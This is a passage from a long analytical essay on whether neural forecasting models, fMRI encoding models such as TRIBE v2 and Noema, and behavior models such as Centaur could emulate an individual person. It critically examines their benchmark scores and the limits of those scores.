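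*POCO* provides a harder test, because most of its data come from animals behaving spontaneously. Its five datasets come from zebrafish, mice and worms, and the model forecasts 16 steps ahead, up to about 15 seconds. It combines a forecast from each neuron's own past with an adjustment for the state of the whole population. The score compares its squared error with that of a baseline that just copies the last recorded value:

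score = 1 − (model's error / copying error)

After training on several animals of the same species, the model scored between 0.21 and 0.53, depending on the dataset.

These numbers look like shares of variance but are not. If a neuron's activity has variance *σ*² and its present value has a correlation of *ρ* with the value to be forecast, copying has an average squared error of 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). Always predicting the neuron's average has an error of *σ*², and therefore a score of

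1 − 1 / (2(1 − *ρ*))

When *ρ* is zero, this comes to 0.5, so if activity changed so fast that the last value carried no information about the next, someone who made no forecast would still score 0.5. Calcium signals change more slowly than that, especially over the first few steps, so *POCO*'s scores reflect some forecasting skill, but they can't be read as the fraction of brain activity that the model explains.

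Using activity from the whole population again gave only a small gain at the level of single cells. In a zebrafish dataset with about 77,000 neurons per fish, the full model scored 0.429, and a version that used only each neuron's own past activity scored 0.417. In a second zebrafish dataset, the simpler version scored slightly higher. The full model had a clearer advantage when the modelers first compressed the activity into 512 broad patterns, which suggests that it captured shifts in the brain's overall state better than the effects of particular cells on one another.

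Combining data from several animals also gave mixed results. Training on several fish raised the score from 0.466 to 0.525 in one dataset, but training on several mice scored barely higher than training on one (0.420 against 0.415). Adding other species made the mouse forecasts slightly worse. In the zebrafish benchmark, Immer and colleagues found that first training on up to eight other fish did not help, whereas adding about 14% more data from the same fish cut the error by 1.5%.

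*POCO* includes a simulation that may explain this. Its authors generated groups of artificial brains by starting with one random set of connections, *J*₀, and mixing in a different random set for each individual:

*J*ᵢ = √(1 − *η*²) · *J*₀ + *η* · *ε*ᵢ

A larger *η* makes the individuals less alike. Training on several individuals helped more when *η* was at most 0.05 than when their connections were unrelated. At 0.05, the correlation between two individuals' connection strengths is 1 − *η*², or 0.9975. This shows that pooling can help most when systems are nearly identical. The figure doesn't estimate how alike real brains must be for it to help, because animals of the same species share much more than a random network can represent, such as cell types and the layout of regions.

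Models that predict visual responses in mice can transfer to new animals because early visual processing is much the same in every mouse. A shared core can learn this processing from any of them, and individuals differ mostly in which feature each cell responds to. Forecasts of spontaneous activity depend more on the individual's connections and current state. Copying a person by adapting a model of other people would require both kinds of prediction to transfer.

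Differences between laboratories make pooling data harder still. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together*, an opinion piece whose author founded a company that works on data standards, gives the example of a small voltage that arises where a recording pipette meets the surrounding fluid. Some labs correct for this voltage and others don't, often without reporting which, so their measurements of identical cells can differ by 10 to 15 millivolts. A model trained on both sets may fit the difference in method as if it were a difference between brains.

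### More data and larger models

Language model developers have found that error falls predictably as they increase training text, the number of weights and computing power together. The Transmitter reports that the brain-implant company Neuralink is among the groups betting that brain models will improve in the same way, but it gives no details of Neuralink's model or data.

The most informative test so far is *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The recordings came from 323 sessions in which the mice watched films, photographs and artificial patterns. One network learned several tasks, depending on which data were hidden from it. It could forecast a second of activity from the second before, with or without the video, infer some neurons' activity from that of others, or estimate the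 animal's running speed and the position and size of its pupils. The network's scores are correlations on single trials, not corrected for noise.

| Weights in the model | Sessions | Forecast from past activity | Forecast with video added | From 256 other neurons and video | Running and pupils from neural activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
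| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

Training on more data improved the models on every task, but adding weights stopped helping beyond about 80 million, even with one of the largest collections of single-neuron recordings ever assembled. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and still improve when developers add more. Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are limited by a lack of data, not computing power, citing their finding that larger models gained more from extra recording sessions than small ones did.

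The gains from data are steady but slow. Going from 8 sessions to 323, a little more than five doublings, raised the small model's correlation by 0.04 for forecasts from past activity and by 0.07 for forecasts with video, or roughly 0.01 per doubling. Even the table's best score for predicting neural activity, 0.37, corresponds to only about 14% of the variance on a single trial. Some of the remaining 86% is measurement noise that no amount of data would make predictable, but the uncorrected scores can't show how much.

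Extra sessions might also help more if they were more varied. Willeke and colleagues saw signs that their stimuli were not varied enough, and they cite work on motor cortex in monkeys and people in which the variability of the data also limited the benefits of scale. They call for richer tasks and more varied stimuli as well as larger recordings. The only behavior in their data is what a head-fixed mouse does spontaneously on a wheel.

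Willeke and colleagues raise the possibility that brain models will gain qualitatively new abilities at some larger scale, as language models seemed to. Their results show no sign of such a jump, as performance rises smoothly with scale. The comparison with language models may not hold either, because internet text covers nearly every subject people write about, while the 323 recording sessions cover one part of the mouse brain in one kind of situation, watching a screen.

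Smaller studies also found that more data improves these models. Wang's team attributes most of the improvement in its model to more recordings, and *POCO* improved with both longer recordings and more sessions. Simeon and colleagues studied how such models scale in *C. elegans*, the animal for which a complete recording is closest to being practical, but they looked only at predictions one step ahead. None of this work establishes how prediction over minutes or hours improves with scale, which is what someone planning an emulation would most want to know.

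### Running a model on its own predictions

The forecasting studies contain some discouraging evidence about free runs. *POCO*'s comparison included a basic autoregressive transformer, a network of the type behind chatbots, which forecasts one step at a time from its own output. When trained on single recordings, it did worse on four of the five datasets than copying the last value. Immer and colleagues likewise got better forecasts when their model predicted a given future image directly than when it predicted each image from the one before. Their model can therefore predict what the fish's brain might look like in 20 seconds without predicting the 19 seconds in between.

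But the same transformer beat *POCO* on data from simulated networks. So running a model on its own predictions can work in principle, and the difficulty seems to come partly from real recordings, which are noisier and have statistical properties that change over time.

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet et al., 2025) comes closer to what the proposal requires. Its model first converts calcium signals into the probability that each neuron is spiking. In a free run, it predicts each step from the last four seconds of activity and the stimulus. When tested on a fish that was not in its training data, the predicted activity neither died out nor exploded, and the error grew less than proportionally to the number of steps.

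Both results are encouraging, but they could have less impressive explanations. The error may level off because the model's predictions keep following the real brain's activity, or because they are already so inaccurate that the error can't grow much. The one-step error, less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, is also hard to judge without a baseline. If the average probability of a spike were 0.02, a model that always predicted no spike would have an error of 0.02. Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues show that the model's predictions resemble the fish's usual patterns of activity, but they made that comparison with one-step predictions, which the model still made from real data.

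A second network estimates the fish's behavior from brain activity. On the held-out fish, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.42 with the real behavior, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance. Together, the two networks can produce both brain activity and movement, as the 2021 recipe required. But they do not form a closed loop, because the stimulus comes from the recording and does not respond to the model's movements. If the model turns left where the real fish turned right, the scene still moves as though the model had turned right.

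The team also used the model to simulate perturbation. Randomly stimulating the model's neurons produced only a narrow range of behaviors. When a search program adjusted the stimulation to produce a chosen behavior, it found patterns that led to many new behaviors. These results come only from simulation, and this kind of search can easily find patterns that exploit the model's errors, since they can work just as well as patterns that reflect real biology. Stimulating the same neurons in a living fish would help tell the two apart.

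Sourmpis and colleagues found that generic networks did poorly on a test of this kind in mice. *OmniMouse* and the zebrafish benchmark score models only on undisturbed activity, so a model could rank high on either and still fail such a test.

Mitelut's rodent project was meant to go beyond all of these models by using freely moving animals. The earlier studies drew most of their training data from head-fixed mice or immobilized fish, and the behavior their models predict is limited to running speed, pupil changes or attempts to swim. To model a mouse exploring an enclosure, a network would also have to track where the walls are and what the mouse can smell, and update both with every step.

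A closed loop would be easier to try with larval zebrafish. In the benchmark experiment, a computer program controlled what the fish saw, moving the pattern on a screen according to how hard the fish tried to swim. Researchers could connect a model to the same program in place of the fish, run it for ten minutes and compare its swimming with that of several real fish, including how it adapts when the program changes the effect of each stroke. The leading video model can't be tested this way in its current form. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it has no body, no representation of how the stimulus drives neural activity and no way of turning that activity into tail movement.

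## Models trained on human brain imaging

The largest models of the human brain are trained on fMRI data. Because fMRI measures blood oxygen, a model can learn about neurons only to the extent that their activity changes blood oxygen levels.

### What the blood signal preserves

When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, extra blood flows to the patch, and the signal peaks about five seconds later. To a fair approximation, the scanner's reading *y* is a weighted sum of the patch's recent activity:

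*y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*τ*) · *n*(*t* − *τ*) + noise

Here *n* is the total activity of the neurons in the patch, and *h*(*τ*) is the size of the blood response *τ* seconds after a brief burst. One simple curve for *h* is *τ*⁵ · *e*^(−*τ*), which peaks at five seconds. If the activity rises and falls *f* times a second, this curve shrinks the rhythm to the following fraction of the size that a very slow rhythm would have:

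1 / (1 + (2π*f*)²)³

| Rhythm in the neurons' activity | Share left in the blood signal |
|---|---|
| One cycle every 30 seconds | 88% |
| One cycle every 10 seconds | 37% |
| One cycle every 2 seconds | 0.08% |
| One cycle a second | 0.0015% |

The exact figures depend on the curve, which varies between people and brain regions, but anything much faster than a cycle every few seconds is lost in the noise. People speak two or three words a second, so most of the steps by which a brain follows a sentence are too fast to show up individually. The images also look almost the same whether one region becomes active 50 milliseconds before another or 50 milliseconds after, although the order would be a clue to which region drives the other.

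The total *n* also doesn't show which neurons were active. If half the cells in a patch respond to one face and the other half to another, both faces may produce the same reading. Researchers can recover some of this information by comparing neighboring patches, because the two kinds of cell are rarely mixed perfectly evenly, but they can't recover the activity of single cells.

The blood's slow response makes forecasts look better than they are. Suppose the neurons in a patch fired completely at random, and so unpredictably. With the curve above and no measurement noise, the blood signal would still correlate at 0.95 with its value one second later and at 0.81 with its value two seconds later. Xu (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, found a related effect in simulations. When the neural activity followed the same rules but the blood responded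 more slowly, predictions generally stayed accurate over longer free runs. A long, accurate free run is therefore weaker evidence of a good brain model on fMRI data than on spikes.

### How TRIBE v2 works

Meta AI released the model TRIBE v2 in March 2026, and d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe it in detail. It predicts the fMRI signal of someone watching a film or listening to a story, in three steps:

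1. Three existing AI models, whose weights stay fixed, convert the video, the sound and the transcript into lists of numbers twice a second.
2. A transformer combines these numbers over a window of 100 seconds.
3. A layer of weights specific to each person converts the result into one prediction a second for each of 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 small cubes deeper in the brain.

For person *i*, the prediction is

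*y*ᵢ(*t*) = *W*ᵢ · *F*(stimulus, *c*ᵢ)

where *F* is the shared network, *c*ᵢ is a short learned code for the person and *W*ᵢ is the layer in step 3. Meta AI advertises a 70-fold increase in resolution over similar models. Even so, the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each point on it represents nearly 800,000 of them.

The formula has no term for the brain's own earlier activity, so TRIBE v2 can't do a free run. Given the same film twice, it predicts the same responses both times, although a real viewer would know the ending on the second viewing. It would also be hard to run live, because the features for each moment of sound contain information about later moments in the same minute of audio.

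To save memory, the developers also averaged the video features over the whole picture, which discards information about where things are. They expect this to make predictions worse in the early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field. The lost information matters little for predicting which regions respond to a face, but a model would need it to reach for a cup.

### How well it predicts new people

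Meta's announcement describes a dataset of more than 700 volunteers. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 of them and tested it on 666 hours from the other 695. Four people supplied nearly 60% of the training data, about 67 hours each, mostly while watching the sitcom *Friends*.

Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicted the average response of a group of new people better than most individual members' recordings did. Its best result came from people watching films in an unusually powerful scanner. Its predictions for them had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice the median person's correlation.

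This comparison can mislead anyone planning to copy an individual. Averaging removes the noise in each recording, but it also removes whatever is peculiar to each viewer. The median person's correlation of about 0.2 implies that only around 4% of the variation in that person's recording was shared with the group. The other 96% is a mixture of scanner noise, personal reactions and passing thoughts. TRIBE v2's predictions match the group average better than most people's recordings do because they leave out all of that variation, but an emulation of an individual would have to include some of it.

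When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave the model up to an hour of recordings from each new person, its predictions for that person improved, and scored two to four times as high as those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same data. This supports Gwern's idea of adapting a shared model to each person, as the mouse experiments did for each mouse. But an hour of recordings from someone watching films mostly shows how strongly each part of their brain responds to features such as speech or movement.

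The scores for individuals are still low. An earlier version of TRIBE, which predicted only 1,000 larger regions, won a 2025 competition against 262 other teams with an average correlation of 0.21, which means it explained less than 5% of the variance. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours of training data per person, with no sign of leveling off. Going from 50 hours to 100 would therefore help about as much as going from 5 to 10.

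The team also caught an error like the one that spoiled the EEG experiments. Scanner signals drift slowly during a session, and the model's long window meant that drift could raise its score in areas that are otherwise hard to predict. They removed the drift before training, which lowered the scores but made them more trustworthy.

### Repeating old experiments in simulation

D'Ascoli and colleagues then used TRIBE v2 to repeat classic experiments. In the visual experiments, they showed a picture for one second every eight seconds, which is very unlike a film. They compared the model's predictions with average responses from real volunteers.

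| Comparison | Areas the model picked out |
|---|---|
| Faces, places, bodies or written characters against other pictures | The area known to specialize in each |
| Speech against other sounds | Language areas, especially those near the auditory cortex |
| Sentences about emotional pain against physical pain | Two areas that respond more to emotional pain |
| Sentences against lists of words | More activity on the left side, and in areas that process meaning |
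| Complex against simple sentences | More activity on the left side, and in areas that process grammar |

This is good evidence that what the model learned from films and stories carries over to artificial experiments. But neuroscientists chose these comparisons for the original studies because nearly everyone's brain gives the same result, so a model of the average brain should do well on them. The developers also knew the results in advance.

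In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, an outside group (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) gave TRIBE v2 less familiar images, taken from an experiment in which people had looked at bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. The model predicted the right direction for 11 of the 14 reported differences in brain activity, with most of the agreement in visual areas. Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time if the differences were independent, but activity in nearby brain regions is correlated. This result also doesn't show whether the model got the sizes of the differences right, or whether it predicted differences that people don't show.

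Accurate predictions of fMRI responses don't identify a single mechanism, because very different models can predict them equally well. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a readable program of 14 computations that predicts responses to pictures. In early visual cortex, one of the best-understood parts of the brain, the program was as accurate as AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognize objects. In ventral visual cortex, which handles objects and faces, the program scored 0.317 and AlexNet scored 0.391, so fMRI can distinguish some models.

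### Noema's simulated perturbations

Noema, a model released in December 2026, covers only vision but can answer more kinds of question. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes one network that does three jobs, depending on what the user supplies:

- Encoding predicts brain activity from an image.
- Decoding works out what someone saw from their brain activity.
- Completion fills in the rest of the brain activity from part of it, with or without the image.

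Adeli trained the model separately on two sets of recordings from powerful 7-tesla MRI scanners. It scored highest of the models compared on encoding, and on completion when the image was supplied. Unlike TRIBE v2, it can use activity in one brain region to predict activity in another, which an emulation would need to do.

Adeli used this ability to simulate perturbations. Noema predicts the activity that an image will cause, the user changes the activity of one region, and the model predicts how the other regions would respond. These simulations were tested against existing recordings of people who had seen each image several times. Activity in some regions tends to rise and fall together from one viewing of an image to the next. Noema's simulated responses matched these correlations more closely than those of ridge regression, a standard linear method.

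Using repeated viewings of one image was a sensible precaution, because two regions that merely both respond to faces would otherwise appear linked. But because nobody stimulated a brain, the correlations could come from one region driving another, or from anything that affects both and changes between viewings, such as drowsiness, breathing or head movement. If two regions had a hidden common driver, like the earlier pair of neurons, a model could match their correlation perfectly and score well on Adeli's test, yet be completely wrong about what stimulating one region would do to the other.

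*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, which tested a method of inferring connections in simulated cultures of neurons, similarly warns against treating inferred connectivity as a substitute for real wiring. The method inferred the wiring more reliably from activity between the network's collective bursts than from the bursts themselves. Swings in a person's alertness might cause similar errors in a model trained on their brain activity.

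Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how brain regions interact, which is reasonable if real experiments follow. Researchers can stimulate one region of a volunteer's brain with magnetic pulses through the skull and record the effects in other regions with fMRI. The most informative pairs to test would be regions whose activity is strongly correlated but which have no strong connection between them.

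### Models that continue without a film

Some fMRI models reproduce the brain's activity at rest. *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes models that an international team built, one for each of 6,986 people aged 18 to 100. Each model uses biological equations for 90 connected brain regions. The team adjusted each model's parameters until it generated an fMRI signal resembling that person's resting recording, then estimated features such as the balance between excitation and inhibition.

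These features differed between healthy people and those with Alzheimer's disease or other forms of cognitive decline, so the models may become useful in medicine. The team calls them "digital twin brains", but each region averages well over 100 million neurons. The models also reproduce the activity of a brain at rest, rather than one following a conversation. The team has not yet tested whether they predict how a person will change over time or after treatment.

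A model could also take both a film and the brain's own recent activity as input. Xu tested this on three sets of fMRI recordings and found that adding recent measurements greatly improved predictions, but the benefit generally faded as the model ran on without new ones. The regions where recent measurements helped most tended to be those where people's responses to the same film differed most. A free-running copy of a brain would have no new measurements from these regions.

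### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute at Stanford launched a much larger effort, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, on November 2, 2026. According to The Transmitter, the project aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are paying for it with help from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that, as of November 11, the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers.

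The researchers plan to record each person with 7-tesla fMRI, which can locate activity to about a millimeter, and with MEG sensors in a wearable helmet. Each round of experiments will add another kind of mental activity. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), a Slovenian news item, lists perception, memory, language, movement and decision-making. The researchers also plan to test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data, compare it with simpler models, and release the data and models to other scientists.

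The researchers want the model to help explain the brain and eventually guide treatment. Daniel Yamins, one of them, told Chan that they hope to predict where to stimulate a brain to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one. As with Noema, recordings of undisturbed brains alone may not be enough for that.

The boldest part of the plan is the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's super-resolution hypothesis, which is that a model trained to match the fMRI, the magnetic recordings and the person's behavior will describe brain activity in finer detail than any of them, perhaps rivaling recordings from inside the skull. Combining the methods should add detail. For example, if fMRI shows that two regions responded to a word, and the magnetic recordings show two peaks a tenth of a second apart, a model may be able to infer which region responded first.

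This approach has two limits. First, the team will record with the two machines in turn, so it can match only activity that recurs when the person sees the same scene again. A stray thought during the MRI scan won't appear in the magnetic recording. Second, where the combined data are still ambiguous, the model must fill in the detail from what it has learned about brains in general, much as software that sharpens a blurred photograph can produce a realistic face that belongs to somebody else. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

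By the standards of brain imaging, the project is huge. It would collect 31 times as many hours as TRIBE v2 had for training, from four times as many people. But divided among the volunteers, it comes to

14,000 hours / 100 people = 140 hours each

At 16 waking hours a day, that is less than nine days, or about 0.06% of the waking life of a 40-year-old. Even counting the hours of magnetic recording, it is only about twice the 67 hours from each of TRIBE v2's four main subjects. The steady gains that d'Ascoli and colleagues found would therefore not improve the predictions for any one person very much.

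The doubts reported in The Transmitter are about a predictive model for research, and copying a volunteer would take far more data. Prompting one memory a minute for all 140 hours would yield only 8,400 memories, but the team plans to spend the time on many other things too.

### What the models leave out

D'Ascoli and colleagues say a fundamental limitation of TRIBE v2 is that it treats the brain as a passive observer. It predicts responses to sights and sounds, but has no policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next. Attaching a decoder that turns brain activity into words would not give it a policy. TRIBE v2 computes all its predicted activity from the input film, so the decoder would mostly return the film's dialogue. Brunton's objection that brain models neglect the body also applies, since TRIBE v2 has no input for touch, balance or smell.

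None of these models contains a person's memories or learns as a person does. An input has no effect on TRIBE v2's predictions once it falls outside the 100-second window.

Stanford's data could help supply the missing policy. The project's volunteers will direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe their experiences, so a model trained on the recordings could learn to predict some of their choices and words as well as their brain activity. Language models tuned on brain data already produce words, but they first learned to write from other people's text.

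The developers do not claim to have built an emulation. Meta AI calls TRIBE v2 a digital twin, Adeli calls Noema a "digital visual brain", and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute says it is building a predictive model. Weiler's episode with Yamins on the institute's podcast is titled *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, and "simulation" is the right word by the definitions that Zanichelli and colleagues use.

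## Models trained on human behavior, with and without brain data

A model can predict people without any brain recordings. Researchers can collect choices, survey answers and interviews from thousands of people at little cost, and none of it requires a scanner. If *b* stands for behavior and *a* for brain activity, as in the 2021 recipe, recordings improve predictions of behavior only where

*P*(next *b* | past *b*, past *a*) ≠ *P*(next *b* | past *b*)

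So anyone who proposes recording brains has to beat a model trained on behavior alone, and such models have become fairly good.

### Ten million choices

The best-known model trained on human behavior is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on the results of 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and planning tasks. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, an average of about 178 each.

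The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had already trained on ordinary text, and tuned it to predict the choices. They left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to each layer:

*Y* = *XW* + *α* · *XL*₁*L*₂

Here *X* is the layer's input, *Y* is its output, *W* is the fixed table of weights and *α* sets the size of the correction. *L*₁ and *L*₂ are thin tables of new weights. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, *W* has 64 million weights, and the two new tables together have 128,000. The new weights equal 0.15% of Llama's size, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

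Binz and colleagues held out 10% of participants for testing. They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's choice. The table shows each average converted back into a typical probability.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
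| A familiar kind of game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialized models because each used one set of parameters for everybody, while psychologists usually fit such models to one person at a time. For the game with a third option, the models used parameters from a game with two options.

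In free runs, Centaur also played games by continuing from its own earlier choices. In one game with two slot machines, it scored about 54 points and people scored about 53. In another game, some people repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time, while others plan ahead using what they know about the game. Centaur's runs included both strategies and mixtures of the two.

That last result is impressive, but it describes a population. A model can simulate planners and non-planners in the right proportions even if it can't predict which kind a given person is. Psych-101 contained very little information about individual differences, so Centaur could infer what a new participant was like only from their earlier choices in the same session.

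### Habits and instructions

Several groups have argued that Centaur relies more on people's habits than on the tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over specialized models came from patterns in the sequence of past choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but did worse than them on some tasks when the researchers removed the choice history.

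Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one test they deleted the instructions, in a second they replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, and in a third they deleted everything except the participants' choices. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks in the first two tests, and on two of the four in the third.

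The false order is the weakest of these tests. The text still included the participant's earlier choices, many of which were not J, and a sensible observer who had watched someone ignore an order 20 times would predict that they would do so again. The test with only the choices is stronger, because it shows how much a model can predict without any information about what the person is deciding. Centaur still did best with the original text, so it does use the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks don't refute the whole approach, but that the critics had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

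A model can legitimately use a person's habits to predict their choices, since habits are part of how a person behaves. But this can fail when the person is no longer there to supply the previous choice. Suppose someone presses the left button 55 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then presses the right button 45 times. A rule that predicts a repeat of the person's last choice makes one mistake in the session. If the same rule runs on its own output, it keeps choosing the left button and never switches.

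Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur for this failure and found it. In their first game, one slot machine paid off 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice of a simulated player, a standard mathematical model of learning, better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the swap less than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. Because the player was simulated, the result shows that Centaur departed from an idealized learner rather than from real people.

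The other two tests used human data. In a card-sorting test absent from its training, Centaur kept following outdated rules, and lost track of correct ones, much more often than people do. In a slot-machine game, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left. This partly conflicts with Binz and colleagues, who had reported a good match with people in the same game, including a human level of exploration. Part of the difference may come from what the teams measured. Binz's team compared total scores and fitted parameters, while Namazova's looked at how play changed from round to round, which is the better test for an emulation.

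Centaur also lacks some human weaknesses. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*, reports a test in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for a person. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves this way because it lacks the most basic limits on human thought. Training on Psych-101 did not force the model to have a short memory, because it only had to assign the right probabilities to responses in experiments where a better memory usually did no harm.

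Centaur's match to human reaction times is also weaker evidence than it seems. People take longer to make choices they are uncertain about, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate response times, and accounted for 87% of the variance in them. Llama's uncertainty already accounted for 75%. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that this uncertainty is calculated entirely from the predicted choices, so it adds no independent evidence that the model works through a decision as a person does.

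Some critics object mainly to the idea that Centaur explains anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. Binz agreed in a New York Times interview (2025) that it was not yet a theory of the mind. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, including Binz, accept more practical criticisms in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), namely that models like Centaur may use shortcuts, drift toward an average person and fail in unfamiliar conditions. They recommend using the models to suggest hypotheses and continually checking the models against new human data. They are also adding age, nationality and questionnaire scores to the training data so that Centaur can simulate, for example, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, though that description would still fit many people.

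### A closer match to the brain without brain data

Centaur was trained without brain recordings, but Binz and colleagues found that the training made the model's internal activity better at predicting human brain activity. They used fMRI data from 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the planning game. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's internal activity, then tested it on a part of the session not used for fitting. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama at every layer they compared. The highest correlation between its predictions and the recorded activity was about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14% of the variance.

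The benefit nearly vanished outside such games. On scans of five people reading simple sentences, tuning raised the average correlation by only 0.007, and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such matches are easy to produce. They gave general-purpose chatbots an example of activity across 14 brain regions and had them write out a predicted pattern for every decision in the planning game. The patterns from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human ones. But Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could score very well by copying the example every time, because some regions are always more active than others in a given task. Binz's team predicted how each region's activity changed from moment to moment, and copying an average pattern would not help with that.

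Their other comparison has a similar weakness. General-purpose models with some background on the game came close to Centaur at predicting choices, and the best of them gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of 58%. When the team removed information about the reward on the current trial, which a participant doesn't have when choosing, that model's figure fell to 51%, barely better than tossing a coin.

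The finding that training on behavior alone brings a model somewhat closer to the brain therefore holds, at least for tasks like the ones in its training. This is a problem for supporters of brain recordings, because a model can already learn from behavior some of what it would learn from the recordings. It is unclear how much, but the model predicts only a seventh of the variance in a blurred signal, so the recordings could still add a lot.

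Jagadish and colleagues give the best reason to think neural data would help models trained on behavior. Two programs can make the same choices for different reasons, and neural data can help tell them apart because each program implies something different about quantities inside the brain, such as how much the person values an option. For example, two people might both turn down a bet, one because they dread losing and the other because they misread the odds. Their behavior would be identical until someone explained the odds more clearly, but a recording that tracked how they valued the bet might distinguish them earlier.

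### Copies built from interviews

Other researchers have tried to model particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an "agent" of each participant by giving a language model what that person had said about themselves. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which summarizes the work, the researchers interviewed 1,052 people and compared each person's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with their agent's. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

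That figure is a ratio:

score = (agent's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves two weeks later)

If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% means the agent gets 68% right. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a copy can't be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. It resembles the noise correction in studies of visual cortex and shares its drawback of treating every change of mind as noise.

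The ratio can also be high for a model that has no information about the individual. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to some question, and people repeat their own answer 80% of the time. An agent that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time and score 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%. So the 85% score of Park's agents doesn't mean that they captured 85% of what distinguishes one person from another. It also doesn't mean that they were as crude as the agent in this example, since real surveys contain many questions, some with much more varied answers, and Park and colleagues report that rich self-reports made their agents more accurate.

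A better measure is how much an agent improves on one that knows only the person's demographics. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) makes this comparison for attitudes to retirement. It tests agents with and without the person's earlier survey answers against real respondents, on questions about retirement and other topics, such as life satisfaction.

Averages are hard to beat even when predicting the answers of whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that starts from conventional statistics and adjusts them. Its predicted distribution of answers was off by about 4.5 percentage points on questions left out of its training, from types of survey it had seen, compared with 5.6 points for the national figure. The same paper cites SOCRATES, a language model tuned on individual people's responses in experiments, and reports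 that tuning improved its match to the distribution of answers in new studies by 26%.

It also cites research in which language models imitating people from written descriptions alone distorted the range of opinions and exaggerated the effects of experiments. Such errors are worrying in a copy of a person. A model given only the description "cautious, religious farmer" may answer every question as a stereotypical one would, and so be wrong where the real farmer is unusual.

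Surveys also measure what people say rather than what they do. An agent that reproduces someone's answer to a question about honesty might not return a lost wallet when that person would. It has the same limits as the language model trained on a diary described earlier, although a good interviewer can choose the questions.

### Tuning AI models on brain recordings

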